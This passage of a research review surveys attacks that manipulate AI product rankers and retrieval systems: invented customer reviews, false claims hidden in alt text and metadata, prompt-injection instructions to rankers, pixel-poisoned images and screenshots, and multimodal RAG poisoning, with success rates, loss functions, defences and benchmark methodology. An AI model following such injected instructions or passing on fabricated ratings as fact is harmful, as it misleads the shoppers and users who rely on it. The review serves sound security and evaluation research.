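They measured how prominently a source featured in an AI-written answer. An automated evaluation scored each source from 0 to 5 on seven qualities, such as relevance and uniqueness, and averaged the scores. If this average is $v$ before the edit and $v'$ after it, the improvement is

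$$\frac{v'-v}{v+1}\times 100\%.$$

When the answering model received image captions along with the text, the method improved visibility by 1.12%, compared with 0.71% for rewriting the text to be more fluent. For a source that starts with a score of 3, a 1.12% improvement adds 0.045 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that users may not notice such a gain.

When the answering model received only text, visibility fell by 1.01% on average. This fall was due to one of the six collections, made up of long technical manuals, where visibility dropped by 10.51%. In the other five, it rose by an average of 0.89%. A caption can evidently get lost in a long text or distract from it, but product descriptions are usually much shorter.

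A seller can learn little about VLM rankers from the study. The answering model, GLM-4-9B, received captions instead of the pictures themselves. The sources were encyclopaedia articles, academic papers, recipes and manuals, and the study measured prominence in a written answer rather than a place on a list.

### Invented reviews and arguments

To test their attack, CORE, Jin and colleagues collected ten Amazon search results for each of 200 products in 15 categories and gave the lists to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. The last product on each list was the target. Without an edit, it never reached the top five, because the models mostly kept Amazon's order.

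In the main version of the attack, a language model reads the request and all ten products, then writes an argument for the order the attacker wants. The attack adds this text to the target's description and asks the ranker for a new list. If the new list is not similar enough to the order the attacker wants, the language model revises the text and the attack tries again. The language model can also rewrite the argument as a customer review, beginning with words such as "After buying this item, I compared it to alternatives".

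With the most effective kind of text, the target came first in 80.3% of trials, in the top three in 86.6% and in the top five in 91.4%. Jin and colleagues also tried strings of tokens optimised on an open surrogate, Llama-3.1-8B, but these worked less well. For beauty products on GPT-4o, the strings put the target first in 37% of trials, compared with 85% for reviews. The strings were also much easier to spot, with perplexities of 1,000 to 2,000, while the reviews stayed close to the 30 or so typical of ordinary product text.

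The attacker in this experiment knows the shopper's request and the competing listings, and can query the ranker repeatedly. The same model wrote the text and ranked the products, so the text may have suited that ranker especially well. A seller who has to write one review for many lists would probably gain less.

### False claims on one web page

Answers based on web searches usually draw on many pages, but a business may control only one. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested whether editing one page is enough to change the ranking. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels, vegan pizza places and wildlife tours in particular cities. They saved the pages each model found, edited one that mentioned the target business, and gave the full set back to the model in the same order.

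Each trial used one of 23 techniques. An attacking model had up to 20 attempts to write an effective edit and received the target's new rank after each. The target reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, compared with none of 160 runs with unaltered pages.

Each trial ended at the first success, so some successes could have been lucky. Caville and colleagues therefore tested each successful edit ten more times in new sessions. The target came first in 94% of these runs on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet.

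The next table covers the four sets of trials that used all 23 techniques.

| Added text | Trials in which the target reached first place |
|---|---:|
| Claims and ready-made rankings in the visible text | 10 of 12 |
| Metadata (information about the page that browsers don't display) | 9 of 16 |
| Metadata written in character codes | 8 of 16 |
| Encoded text in the page or in link and image fields | 6 of 16 |
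| Plain text in link titles and image alt text | 5 of 20 |
| Instructions to the model in the visible text | 2 of 12 |

Claims worked much better than instructions placed in the same visible position. But all the trials used only two requests on two models, so the exact rates could be quite different for other requests.

One successful attack promoted a tour operator by changing only link titles and image alt text. General praise, such as a claim to be the city's highest-rated operator, got it at most an honourable mention. The attacking model then copied the style of the evidence given for competitors and invented a first place on a review site, with a rating of 4.9 from 1,057 reviews. This moved the operator to second, though Sonnet's answer said the business was "claiming to be" top-rated. When the attacking model repeated the claim across many links, the operator dropped off the list.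 With fewer repetitions, it came first, and Sonnet's answer gave the invented figures as fact.

Whoever supplies a picture can put claims in its alt text, which most visitors never see. Alt text appeared on 96 of the 110 pages that Caville and colleagues saved, and the tool that fetched the pages passed it to the model. They edited only the saved copies, so the experiment doesn't show whether an altered page would still be found, selected and read in a live search.

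### Instructions addressed to the ranker

An edit can also put instructions to the model in text that it should treat as content, which is called *prompt injection*. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested two kinds of instruction inside a document. One tells the ranker to name this document as the most relevant, and the other redefines relevance so that the document fits it.

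The ranker received four documents, one of them with an instruction at the end. In listwise ranking, the instruction that redefined relevance put that document first in 18% of cases on Qwen3-1.7B, 38% on Qwen3-8B, 97% on Qwen3-14B and almost 100% on GPT-4.1-mini. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they are better at following instructions. Flan-T5, an older family whose encoder reads the whole input in both directions, couldn't produce a valid ranked list, and in pairwise and similar tests it followed the instructions only about 3% of the time.

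These results seem to conflict with those of Caville and colleagues, whose visible instructions succeeded in only 2 of 12 trials. Document length could explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues used web-search passages averaging 56 words, and their attacks tended to work less well on longer documents. Caville and colleagues placed instructions in full web pages. The models also differed, and Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised an instruction, said it was embedded in the source and named the page. Product descriptions are closer in length to the short passages, so a shop can't assume its ranker would ignore such instructions.

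Two earlier text attacks used the same weakness. According to Yin and colleagues, Nestaas and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions by hand, while Pfrommer and colleagues (2024) had a language model write and improve them. Jin and colleagues tested the second method on home and kitchen products and found it less effective than their own reviews and arguments.

An instruction could also appear in a picture, like Seip and Hein's printed words "Choose this product". Results could differ for a ranker that writes out a list.

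### What sellers already do

In *Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues at Pinterest describe how the company tries to make its images more visible in AI search. A VLM generates search queries for the images. The system then builds a collection page of matching images for each topic and links related pages to one another. It covers billions of images and tens of millions of collections.

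Pinterest reports that the system increased organic (unpaid) traffic by 20%. This figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the VLM's queries contributed. The method organises and describes existing pictures in ways that visitors can see.

Some websites also contain text meant to mislead models. Caville and colleagues cite a 2026 study of prompt injection on real websites as evidence that metadata and other parts of a page that aren't displayed can contain such text. None of the works in this section documents a seller using hidden pixel changes on a live service.

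### When competitors edit too

If one mop rises four places on a list, the mops it overtakes lose four places between them. Sellers therefore can't all gain rank from editing. To describe choices between two pictures, Cherep and colleagues use a model in which the probability of choosing picture $a$ depends on how much more appealing it is than picture $b$:

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_a-U_b)}}.$$

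Suppose two pictures are equally appealing, so each wins half the time. If the first seller edits their picture and raises $U_a$ by 1, it wins 73% of the time. If the second seller then makes an equally good edit, both are back at 50%, and both have paid for editing. Neither can safely go back to their old picture alone, because it would win only 27% of the time.

Caville and colleagues cite *C-SEO Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Puerto and colleagues, as evidence that one content provider's gains may not last when several optimise at once.

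Some sellers edit better than others, so competition can change the rankings without making them more useful to buyers. In tests by Cherep and colleagues, pictures edited with VisualTextGrad beat the originals but won only 19% of comparisons with pictures from the two stronger methods. A seller who used it would gain an advantage over unedited listings, then lose it once competitors adopted better tools.

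Buyers can still benefit if sellers compete by adding accurate details, which give the ranker more information, but they lose if sellers compete by adding instructions to the ranker. Yin and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding an instruction to every irrelevant document among a search engine's top 100. On a scale where 1 means that the top ten results are in the best possible order, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.73 to between 0.07 and 0.30, depending on the instruction and its position. The simple keyword search that supplied the documents scored 0.51, so reranking them with the language model made the results worse.

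### Where improvement ends and manipulation begins

Sellers have reason to complain about rankers. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the last product on Amazon's list never reached the top five without an edit, and they argue that this dependence on the initial order harms small businesses. Models also make mistakes about individual products. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, mistook HoMettler's mop set for a pack of pads. A seller who corrects such a mistake by adding "includes mop and bucket" to the caption also helps the buyer.

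Buyers want a ranking to reflect their request and the products' real qualities. An invented rating undermines this, and so can a misleading picture. Cherep and colleagues required edits to keep the underlying item the same but allowed changes to its attributes and minor amenities. They acknowledge that a model may have good reason to prefer some of these changes. But if the new armchairs in a hotel photograph aren't in the actual room, the photograph gives the guest a false description, even if it looks natural.

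A mop photographed in a sunlit kitchen is a harder case. Nothing in the picture is false, and people like such pictures too. But a buyer who wants a sturdy mop can't judge sturdiness from it, and an agent that chooses the mop for its background serves that buyer badly. It's unreasonable to expect sellers to use dull photographs. The fault is in the ranker, which gives weight to something unrelated to the request.

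An edit's stated purpose doesn't determine whether it is manipulation. Chen and colleagues write that caption injection isn't intended to manipulate search results, although its aim is to raise visibility. Jin and colleagues present their work as a response to the disadvantages small businesses face, but their reviews describe purchases that never happened.

It is more useful to ask whether the added content is true, and whether it would still help the product if the buyer knew about it. An accurate caption passes both tests, and an invented review fails the first. An instruction to rank the product first and a hidden pixel change are neither true nor false, but both fail the second test, because a buyer who knew about them would want the ranker to ignore them.

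A seller who won't invent claims needs to know whether true ones work as well as false ones. Caville and colleagues allowed their attacker to invent evidence, so their results don't show this. The claims that raised the tour operator's ranking were specific figures attributed to a review site, which a business with good ratings could supply honestly. Repeating the experiment with only true claims would show how much an honest seller loses by refusing to invent evidence.

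## Getting an image or page into the candidate list

An edit that would raise a listing's rank is useless if the retriever leaves the listing out. The retriever is also a simpler target than a listwise ranker, because it scores each item separately. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) used retrievers' weights to alter pages unrelated to a chosen question. The altered pages came first for that question in 53% to 100% of runs, depending on the retriever, but never reached the top five on a retriever whose weights the attack had not used.

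Most of the evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever finds documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. An altered picture that enters the candidate list may not rank first, and even if it does, it may not change the model's answer, so this section treats these outcomes separately.

### One score per item

A retriever that uses cosine similarity scores an item using only the request's embedding and the item's embedding. In a simplified example with two numbers per embedding, suppose the request's embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the shop passes two mops to the ranker.

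| Item | Embedding | Cosine with the request |
|---|---|---:|
| Mop A | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
| Mop B | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| Target, original picture | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |
| Target, altered picture | (0.70, 0.71) | 0.99 |

The target misses the candidate list with its original picture but comes first with the altered one, and mop B drops out, although the scores of A and B haven't changed. Competitors matter only because their scores set the level that the target must exceed. The attacker needs the retriever's weights and a guess at the request, but not the competing listings, their order or the ranker's prompt, all of which the listwise attack by Du and colleagues used.

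Good competitors raise that level. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding more texts with the correct answer to a collection cut the success rate of one text attack from 62% to 11%. It also reports that retrievers using the dot product are easier to attack than those using cosine similarity. The dot product grows with an embedding's length as well as its direction, which gives the attacker a second way to raise the score.

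A seller usually wants to appear for many requests. If all embeddings have length 1, the sum of an item's similarities to $n$ requests is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(q_i,d)=e_d\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_{q_i},$$

so the best embedding for the item points in the average direction of the requests. "High-quality mop" and "mop for tiles" probably have similar embeddings, and one picture can serve both. If two requests are at right angles, the best compromise has a cosine of 0.71 with each. For 100 requests all at right angles to one another, it is only 0.10.

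Some retrievers keep more detail than a single embedding can hold. ColPali, an open model for finding document pages, computes an embedding for every token of the question and every patch of the page image. For each question token it takes the best-matching patch, then adds up the matches:

$$S(q,d)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;q_i\cdot d_j.$$

Suppose the best patch for "mop" scores 0.7 and the best for "bucket" scores 0.3, for a total of 1.0. If the attacker alters a piece of background until it scores 0.6 for "bucket", the total rises to 1.3. The attacker can use different patches to match different words, but the page's score still doesn't depend on any other page.

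### Earlier attacks on recommenders

Attacks of this kind are older than VLM rankers. Shops also use product pictures in recommenders, which predict what a customer will like from past behaviour instead of a typed request. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) pointed out that platforms often rely on sellers for these pictures, because photographing a whole catalogue is impractical. A seller can therefore raise a product's predicted relevance by altering its picture in ways people don't notice.

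Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, examined recommenders that use pictures to deal with *cold start*, the lack of customer data about a new product. Because the picture replaces the missing data, whoever supplies it has unusual influence. Later work, such as *AUV-Fusion* (2025), combines altered pictures with manipulated user interactions, which a seller can't produce just by editing a listing.

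### Altered screenshots

Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) attacked two retrievers, ColPali and DSE, in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*. DSE is an open retriever that uses one embedding per page. They chose the 100 screenshots, out of about 1.2 million from Wikipedia, that matched a set of test questions worst. They then altered each screenshot separately for ten groups of ten similar questions, using each of three methods. In all 3,000 attempts on each retriever, the altered screenshot ranked first for every question in its group.

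These attempts put no limit on how far a pixel could change, and they were tested on the same questions used to prepare them. Much smaller alterations also worked. One method shrinks the page slightly and changes only a frame around it. In a test with a single page, a frame covering 3% of the image put the page in the top five for every question. A seller could add such a frame without touching the product.

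Getting a page into the results is harder when the attacker doesn't know the questions in advance. Zhuang and colleagues altered pages using about 30,000 questions and tested them on 3,610 others. On DSE, the altered page reached the top ten for 41.9% of questions and came first for 12%. On ColPali, it reached the top ten for 26.4% and came first for 10%. Pages with less visible changes did much worse. When the researchers moved a page into other collections, it reached the top five on DSE for anywhere from almost none to 69% of questions.

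### One page for one question or for all

Shereen and colleagues wanted a page that the retriever would find and that would also change the answer. Their attack lowers a joint loss,

$$L=\lambda_RL_R+\lambda_GL_G,$$

in which the retrieval loss counts twice as much as the answer loss. The retrieval loss is

$$L_R=\sum_{q\in Q^-}S(q,I')-\sum_{q\in Q^+}S(q,I'),$$

where $I'$ is the altered page, $Q^+$ contains the target questions and $Q^-$ all the others. Lowering it makes the page more similar to the target questions and less similar to the rest, so that it doesn't turn up where it would attract notice. The answer loss is

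$$L_G=-\sum_{q\in Q^+}\log p(a_q^+\mid q,I')-\sum_{q\in Q^-}\log p(a_q^-\mid q,I'),$$

where $a_q^+$ is the answer the attacker wants and $a_q^-$ is the correct one. The attack takes 250 gradient steps with a budget of 8/255, starting from a page that is irrelevant to every question.

The collection had 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence. The table shows how often the altered page came first and how often it reached the top five, averaged over three small VLMs and five starting pages.

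| Retriever | One question: first / top five | Five similar questions: first / top five | All questions: first / top five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP-L | 100% / 100% | 83% / 85% | 95% / 100% |
| ColPali | 53% / 93% | 15% / 64% | 0% / 5% |
| GME | 73% / 100% | 21% / 60% | 0% / 16% |

The one-question figures may depend heavily on which question was chosen. In a second collection, of restaurant companies' sustainability reports, the altered page came first in every run on all three retrievers. ColPali's 53% is lower than the figure in the experiment by Zhuang and colleagues, whose attack had no pixel budget and did not have to change an answer.

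CLIP is the exception in the last column because it places text and image embeddings in separate regions. Every unaltered page is therefore some distance from every question, and a page altered so that its embedding falls in the text region can outrank them all. ColPali and GME mix the two kinds of embedding, so no single point is close to all questions. ColPali's scoring rule, which uses the best match among a page's patches, also helps it resist the attack. When Shereen and colleagues replaced the best match with the average over patches, the all-questions page came first in 25% of cases instead of none.

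In a separate test of the answer, the VLM received only the altered page, whether or not the retriever would have found it. The all-questions pages prepared for GME made it give the attacker's intended reply, "I will not reply to you!", almost word for word. But GME never ranked these pages first, so a system that passed only the top-ranked page to the VLM would have answered normally.

For the one-question attack, the similarity between the model's answer and the attacker's target answer ranged from 0.55 to 1.00. Scores near 0.55 are little evidence that the attack worked, because attacks that failed to transfer still scored about 0.46. The target answer was about the same topic as the correct one, so even an unaffected answer resembled it.

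### Without the retriever's weights

When Shereen and colleagues prepared a page using one retriever and tested it on another, it never reached the top five. Using several retrievers didn't help unless the deployed one was among them. Knowing the VLM mattered less for retrieval, because a page prepared with the deployed retriever but a different VLM still came first in 76% of cases.

Another method is to prompt a commercial model to draw a page for a given question and answer. When the attack targeted one question, Gemini-2.5-Flash's pictures ranked first in all runs on CLIP and GME and in 60% on ColPali. The pictures contained readable text, which these retrievers are good at matching. However, the resulting answers had a similarity of only 0.40 to 0.55 to the target answer, about the same as for failed attacks. GPT-5's pictures changed the answer more but ranked first in only 20% to 40%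 of runs. When the attack targeted five questions, pictures from the two models ranked first only 1% of the time.

### Defences tested on the altered pages

One defence gives the VLM five pages instead of one, so that honest pages can outweigh the altered one. On SmolVLM, this removed the effect of attacks prepared for a single page. Attacks prepared for five pages regained about half of the effect with CLIP, but almost none with ColPali or GME.

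Another defence is to have a VLM judge whether the page is relevant, whether the answer fits the question and whether the answer agrees with the page. InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B accepted at most 3% of one-question attacks on average, while SmolVLM accepted 22% to 63%, depending on the criterion. When the attack was also designed to fool a particular judge, that judge accepted 79% to 100%, but the other judges were no easier to fool.

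Shereen and colleagues conclude that adding a judge doesn't make the system more robust. This holds if the attacker knows which judge the system uses, but in their results the defense seems to work much better when the attacker doesn't know. They don't report how often the judges reject honest pages. A relevance check would also be less likely to catch sellers, because a seller's altered picture of a mop is still relevant to a request for mops.

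Rewording the question had little effect on CLIP or GME, where the one-question page still came first in 100% and 80% of runs, but ColPali's rate fell to 20%. A seller who has the retriever's weights may therefore not need to guess a shopper's exact words. Shereen and colleagues didn't test whether their pages still work after JPEG compression.

### A false caption needs a matching picture

*MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan et al., 2025) tested whether changing the text alone is enough. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a caption supporting a false answer, and Stable Diffusion generated a matching image. A stronger version of the attack then changed the image's pixels to raise its CLIP similarity to the question.

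The table gives results for 125 questions, with CLIP passing one picture and its caption to LLaVA.

| Added picture and caption | Retrieved first | Model gives the false answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| False caption, blank picture | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| False caption, unrelated picture | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| False caption, original picture | 43.2% | 4.8% |
| False caption, matching picture | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| False caption, matching picture with pixel changes | 88.8% | 56.8% |

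The failure in the first two rows occurred because the system's retriever compares the question only with the pictures, so no caption could have improved a picture's position. Text would affect the results in a shop whose retriever also embeds titles and descriptions, and Zhang and colleagues found multimodal RAG systems vulnerable to malicious text.

In the third row, the false caption reached the model in 43.2% of cases, but the model gave the false answer no more often than when it never received the caption. It apparently relied on the original picture, which still showed the correct answer.

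Ha and colleagues report that pictures optimised on CLIP also worked on two related retrievers, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. On OpenCLIP, they reduced retrieval of the true picture by up to 56.0%, but false pictures without pixel changes already reduced it by 45.6%. Much of this transfer may therefore come from what the pictures show, which would explain why Shereen and colleagues found no transfer when they started from irrelevant pages.

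### False content in the picture itself

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a false picture without a false caption, which Ha and colleagues had not done. The attack starts with a genuine picture that answers a question and edits the relevant detail. One model plans the edit, an image editor carries it out, and a model checks whether the picture now supports the false answer. This succeeded for 73% of questions in one attempt.

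Suppose the question is how many toes a rooster has, and an attacker changes the toes in a picture of one. Most of the picture stays the same, so its embedding barely changes. If the system retrieves pictures by automatically written captions, the caption will probably still describe a rooster. The false detail matters only when the answering model uses the feet in the picture to answer the question.

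Liang and colleagues added 1,260 such pictures to collections of up to 30,000 ordinary photographs. In the largest collections, the edited picture ranked first for 57% to 88% of questions, depending on the collection and retrieval method. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the false answer in 69.8% of cases on average when given the picture directly. The full process, from retrieval to false answer, succeeded in 40% to 65% of cases. The attack did not use any of these models' weights.

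The retrieval rates are weak evidence of how well the edits would promote a product in a shop. The edits preserve a picture's relevance instead of increasing it. A picture that answers a question about a rare bird also has few rivals in a collection of everyday photographs, whereas a mop in a shop would have hundreds. Liang and colleagues don't report how often the unedited pictures would have come first.

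The answer rates matter more to an agent's user. Changes of colour misled the models in 86.9% of cases, changes to signs in 78.6% and changes in the number of objects in 58.0%. Even when a model had answered correctly without a picture, the edited picture led it to the false answer in 62.4% of cases. An agent looking for a brass lamp has no prior knowledge of a particular listing, so a recoloured photograph may mislead it at least as easily.

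Adding the next two retrieved pictures lowered the rate of false answers from 70.6% to only 63.1%. An edited-image detector blocked 3.9% of the pictures, and a check of automatically generated captions blocked 22.8%.

### From the candidate list to first place

Only Ha and colleagues placed a separate ranker between the retriever and the answer.

| Study | Retrieval | Place after a separate ranker | Answer |
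|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | First to top 100 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Shereen and colleagues | First and top five | Not measured | Mostly with the page supplied directly |
| Ha and colleagues | First | First | After retrieval and ranking |
| Liang and colleagues | First | Not measured | With the picture supplied directly, and after retrieval |

Their pointwise ranker, an older VLM, scored each of five retrieved pictures separately by the probability of "yes" and kept only the highest-scoring one. The next table shows how often that was the attacker's picture.

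| Attacker's picture | Retriever alone | LLaVA ranks, with captions | Qwen-VL-Chat ranks, with captions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False picture and caption | 36.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| The same with pixel changes | 88.8% | 74.4% | 75.2% |

The pixel changes added 52.8 points with the retriever alone and 6.4 points with Qwen-VL-Chat as the ranker. With 125 questions, the 6.4-point gain could be due to chance. The changes exploited weaknesses in CLIP, not all of which were present in the ranker. The ranker still placed pictures and captions higher when they appeared to answer the question, whether or not they were true.

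An attacker who has every model's weights can target all the stages at once. Ha and colleagues did this with a single picture for all questions. They added two terms to the retrieval objective, one for the ranker's "yes" and one for the final answer. When LLaVA both ranked the pictures without captions and answered the questions, the true picture got through 36.0 points less often. When Qwen-VL-Chat answered instead, the drop was only 6.4 points, even though the attack had used the weights of both models. Ha and colleagues suggest that it is harder to make a single picture work against models with different embedding spaces.

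## How manipulation is measured, and why published gains disagree

An attack's reported gain depends partly on how researchers test it. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a different script to rescore texts produced by StealthRank, the method behind MGEO's text search. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05, on a scale where 1 means a move from last place to first. The benchmark covers only text, but it shows which controls a test of image attacks would need.

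### Four measures on one list

Suppose a ranker orders ten mops, and two attackers each promote every mop in turn. Each promotion is a separate run, so several mops in a column below can reach the same place.

| Place before the edit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Place after attack A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Place after attack B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

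The *average rank change* is a target's rank after the edit minus its rank before, averaged over all targets. Both attacks gain a total of 20 places across ten mops, so both score −2.0.

*Normalised rank gain* divides the places gained by the most that any item could gain on that list:

$$\mathrm{NRG}=\frac{r_b-r_a}{n-1},$$

where $r_b$ and $r_a$ are the places before and after the edit and $n$ is the length of the list. The tenth mop gains 9/9 = 1 under attack A and 4/9 = 0.44 under attack B. Averaged over all ten mops, both attacks gain 0.22. The division makes it possible to average over lists of different lengths. If the ranker leaves the target out of its answer, Nimase and colleagues count it as place $n+1$. A mop that drops from first place out of the answer would then score −10/9, which they round up to −1.

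*Promotion to first place* counts the targets that an edit moves into first place from a lower rank. Attack A does this for three mops in ten, and attack B for none. The share of mops that end up first is slightly different because one mop was already first before the edit.

The *selection rate* is the share of trials in which an agent picks the target. An agent that always buys the first item would pick the target in 40% of cases after attack A, but in only 10% after attack B, the same as with no attack. Two attacks with equal average gains can therefore be worth very different amounts to a seller. A selection rate is also hard to interpret without the rate for unedited listings, which depends on the number of items. An agent choosing at random would pick the target 10% of the time among ten mops and 20% of the time in Seip and Hein's five-product shop.

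When every item takes a turn as the target, the average starting place is $(n+1)/2$, so the largest possible average gain is

$$\frac{(n+1)/2-1}{n-1}=\frac12$$

for a list of any length. The average change of −2.25 places that Du and colleagues report for MGEO is therefore a gain of 2.25/9 = 0.25, out of a possible 0.5.

The highest average gain on GEO-Bench's main ranker, Llama-3.1-8B, is 0.179. MGEO's larger gain doesn't show that it is stronger, because the two figures come from different products and rankers. Du and colleagues also tested each edit with the prompt and competitors they had used to prepare it, while most of the attacks in GEO-Bench were tested with a prompt that hadn't been used to prepare them.

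### Averaging over the order of the list

A ranker's bias towards certain positions can look like a preference for a product. In Seip and Hein's shop, when asked only for an action, Kimi-VL chose an unaltered target in an average of 20.1% of trials, and GLM-4.6V in 23.0%. Kimi-VL's rate hardly varied between products, which fits its bias towards the first product in the row. GLM-4.6V chose some products much more often than others, and its rates had a standard deviation of 18.5 points between products. If Seip and Hein had always put the target first, Kimi-VL would have chosen it much more often without any attack.

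Nimase and colleagues deal with this by shuffling each list into ten random orders and taking the median of the target's ten resulting ranks. They use the same ten orders before and after the edit, so a favourable order helps both scores.

The median makes the result less dependent on a single order, but it can hide an effect. Suppose a mop ranks sixth in all ten orders, and an edit lifts it to first in four of them. The median is still sixth, so the gain is zero, although the mop's average place has improved by two. If the edit works in six orders, the median becomes first and the gain is 0.56, although the average place has improved by only three. A real ranker usually sees one order per request, so a seller could benefit from an edit that works four times in ten. An unreliable attack may therefore score low in GEO-Bench and still win some sales.

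### Fifteen text methods under one protocol

GEO-Bench uses 83 lists of seven to ten items from five datasets. Most items are products, but one dataset also contains books, news articles and web pages. Each of the 729 items is the target once. The rankers are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini, all released in 2024. They all receive the same request for a numbered list and reminder that the user will probably choose the first product.

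The 15 methods fall into three groups:

- Three attacks use gradients from Llama-3.1-8B to write a suffix. They are StealthRank, the method from *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, called RAF, and the earlier token-swapping attack by Kumar and Lakkaraju.
- Two attacks have a language model write the suffix. Zero-Shot asks for one and uses it. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries many on the ranker.
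- Ten methods have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the whole description in a fixed style, for example by adding quotations or sounding more authoritative. The rewriting model never sees the ranker.

The table shows the normalised rank gains of the five attacks and the six strongest rewriting styles. The last column is for a *cross-encoder*, a smaller model that ranks pointwise.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Targets moved to first place (Llama) | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Cross-encoder |
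|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's suffixes (30 targets only) | 0.013 | 0% | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.015 |
| RAF suffixes | 0.026 | 6% | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.046 |
| StealthRank suffixes | 0.031 | 10% | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.115 |
| Zero-Shot | 0.053 | 7% | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.135 |
| TAP | 0.179 | 24% | 0.187 | 0.096 | 0.129 |
| Rewrite: all styles combined | 0.125 | 22% | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
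| Rewrite: quotations | 0.105 | 15% | 0.177 | 0.071 | −0.103 |
| Rewrite: citations | 0.098 | 12% | 0.172 | 0.070 | 0.004 |
| Rewrite: statistics | 0.090 | 10% | 0.149 | 0.048 | −0.029 |
| Rewrite: authoritative tone | 0.083 | 9% | 0.096 | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| Rewrite: summary for AI readers | 0.079 | 15% | 0.146 | 0.079 | 0.288 |

On a list of ten, TAP's gain of 0.179 is about 1.6 places, and the gradient suffixes gain 0.1 to 0.3 places. The other four rewriting styles, such as simpler language, gained at most 0.02 on Llama.

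TAP has the highest average on Llama, but its lead over the combined rewrite is not statistically significant after Nimase and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons. On Mistral, the combined rewrite does better than TAP.

The methods that work best are largely the same across the four language models. The rank correlation of the methods' gains between any two models is 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order. The size of the gains varies much more. The combined rewrite gained 3.4 times as much on Mistral as on GPT-4o-mini, so the size of a gain on one ranker poorly predicts its size on another.

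The cross-encoder orders the methods differently from the language models, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.59. Adding quotations raised the target's rank on all four language models but lowered it on the cross-encoder. StealthRank barely changed any language model's rankings but gained 0.115 on the cross-encoder, possibly because its suffixes repeat product words that match the request. A shop that scores items one at a time can't use results from listwise rankers to judge which edits threaten it. Nimase and colleagues warn against treating the cross-encoder as a measure of true relevance, since sellers can manipulate such models too.

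Even the choice of average can change how methods compare. Nimase and colleagues weight the five datasets equally, which gives RAF an average gain of 0.026. RAF gained 0.18 on Ragroll, the largest dataset, but lowered the target's rank on two others. Weighting each target equally instead gives Ragroll 55% of the total weight and raises RAF's average to 0.097, above Zero-Shot's. Every method's results vary by dataset. TAP, for example, gained 0.32 on Ragroll and 0.05 on STSData, a set of 30 books, cameras and coffee machines.

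### Why the ranker's weights did not help

The gradient attacks had the weights of the very model that ranked their texts, yet they did worse than rewrites made with no access at all. The likely reason is that they didn't know the prompt. A gradient attack looks for the suffix

$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\,-\log p(z\mid y,c_0),$$

where $z$ is the answer the attacker wants and $c_0$ is the prompt used in preparation. The benchmark then places $\hat y$ in another prompt, $c_1$. The weights give exact gradients for $c_0$, but nothing in the search rewards a suffix for working under $c_1$.

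The answer an attack is prepared to produce may also not fit the benchmark's prompt. RAF's preparation raises the probability that the model begins a JSON list with the target at the top, but the benchmark asks for a numbered list. Product order can't explain the weak results, because all three gradient attacks shuffle the products during preparation.

Optimised text can be fragile, as an example from Tang and colleagues shows. One StealthRank suffix containing the meaningless phrase "a5-in grinder" put a coffee machine first. At the next check, the phrase had become "price-in grinder", and the model left the machine out of its answer. If changing one word can do this, changing the prompt around the suffix probably can too. By contrast, a claim that a blender's motor is more powerful than its rivals' means the same in any prompt.

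TAP had no access to the ranker's weights, but it could test its texts under the real prompt. A language model first proposed three suffixes, and TAP scored each by the target's average rank over two random orders. The language model then received each score and wrote three new versions. After that, TAP developed the five best suffixes at each of up to five levels, stopping early if one put the target in first place. The search used an average of 74 ranker responses per target.

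TAP and Zero-Shot use the same 8-billion-parameter model to write the texts, so comparing them isolates the value of this feedback. Feedback raised the gain from 0.053 to 0.179. Using a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, to write the texts did not improve TAP further. Some of TAP's successes were luck, as expected when a search keeps the best of many tries. In the search, 61% of the targets reached first place, and 78% of those were still first over ten new orderings.

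The methods also differ in how much text they may write, which complicates the comparison. StealthRank adds 30 tokens and TAP up to 60 words, while a rewrite replaces the whole description. Nimase and colleagues call the rewrites "white-hat", meaning that they don't attack the ranker. But GPT-4o-mini, which writes them, has little information beyond the product's description, so many of the statistics and quotations it adds are probably invented.

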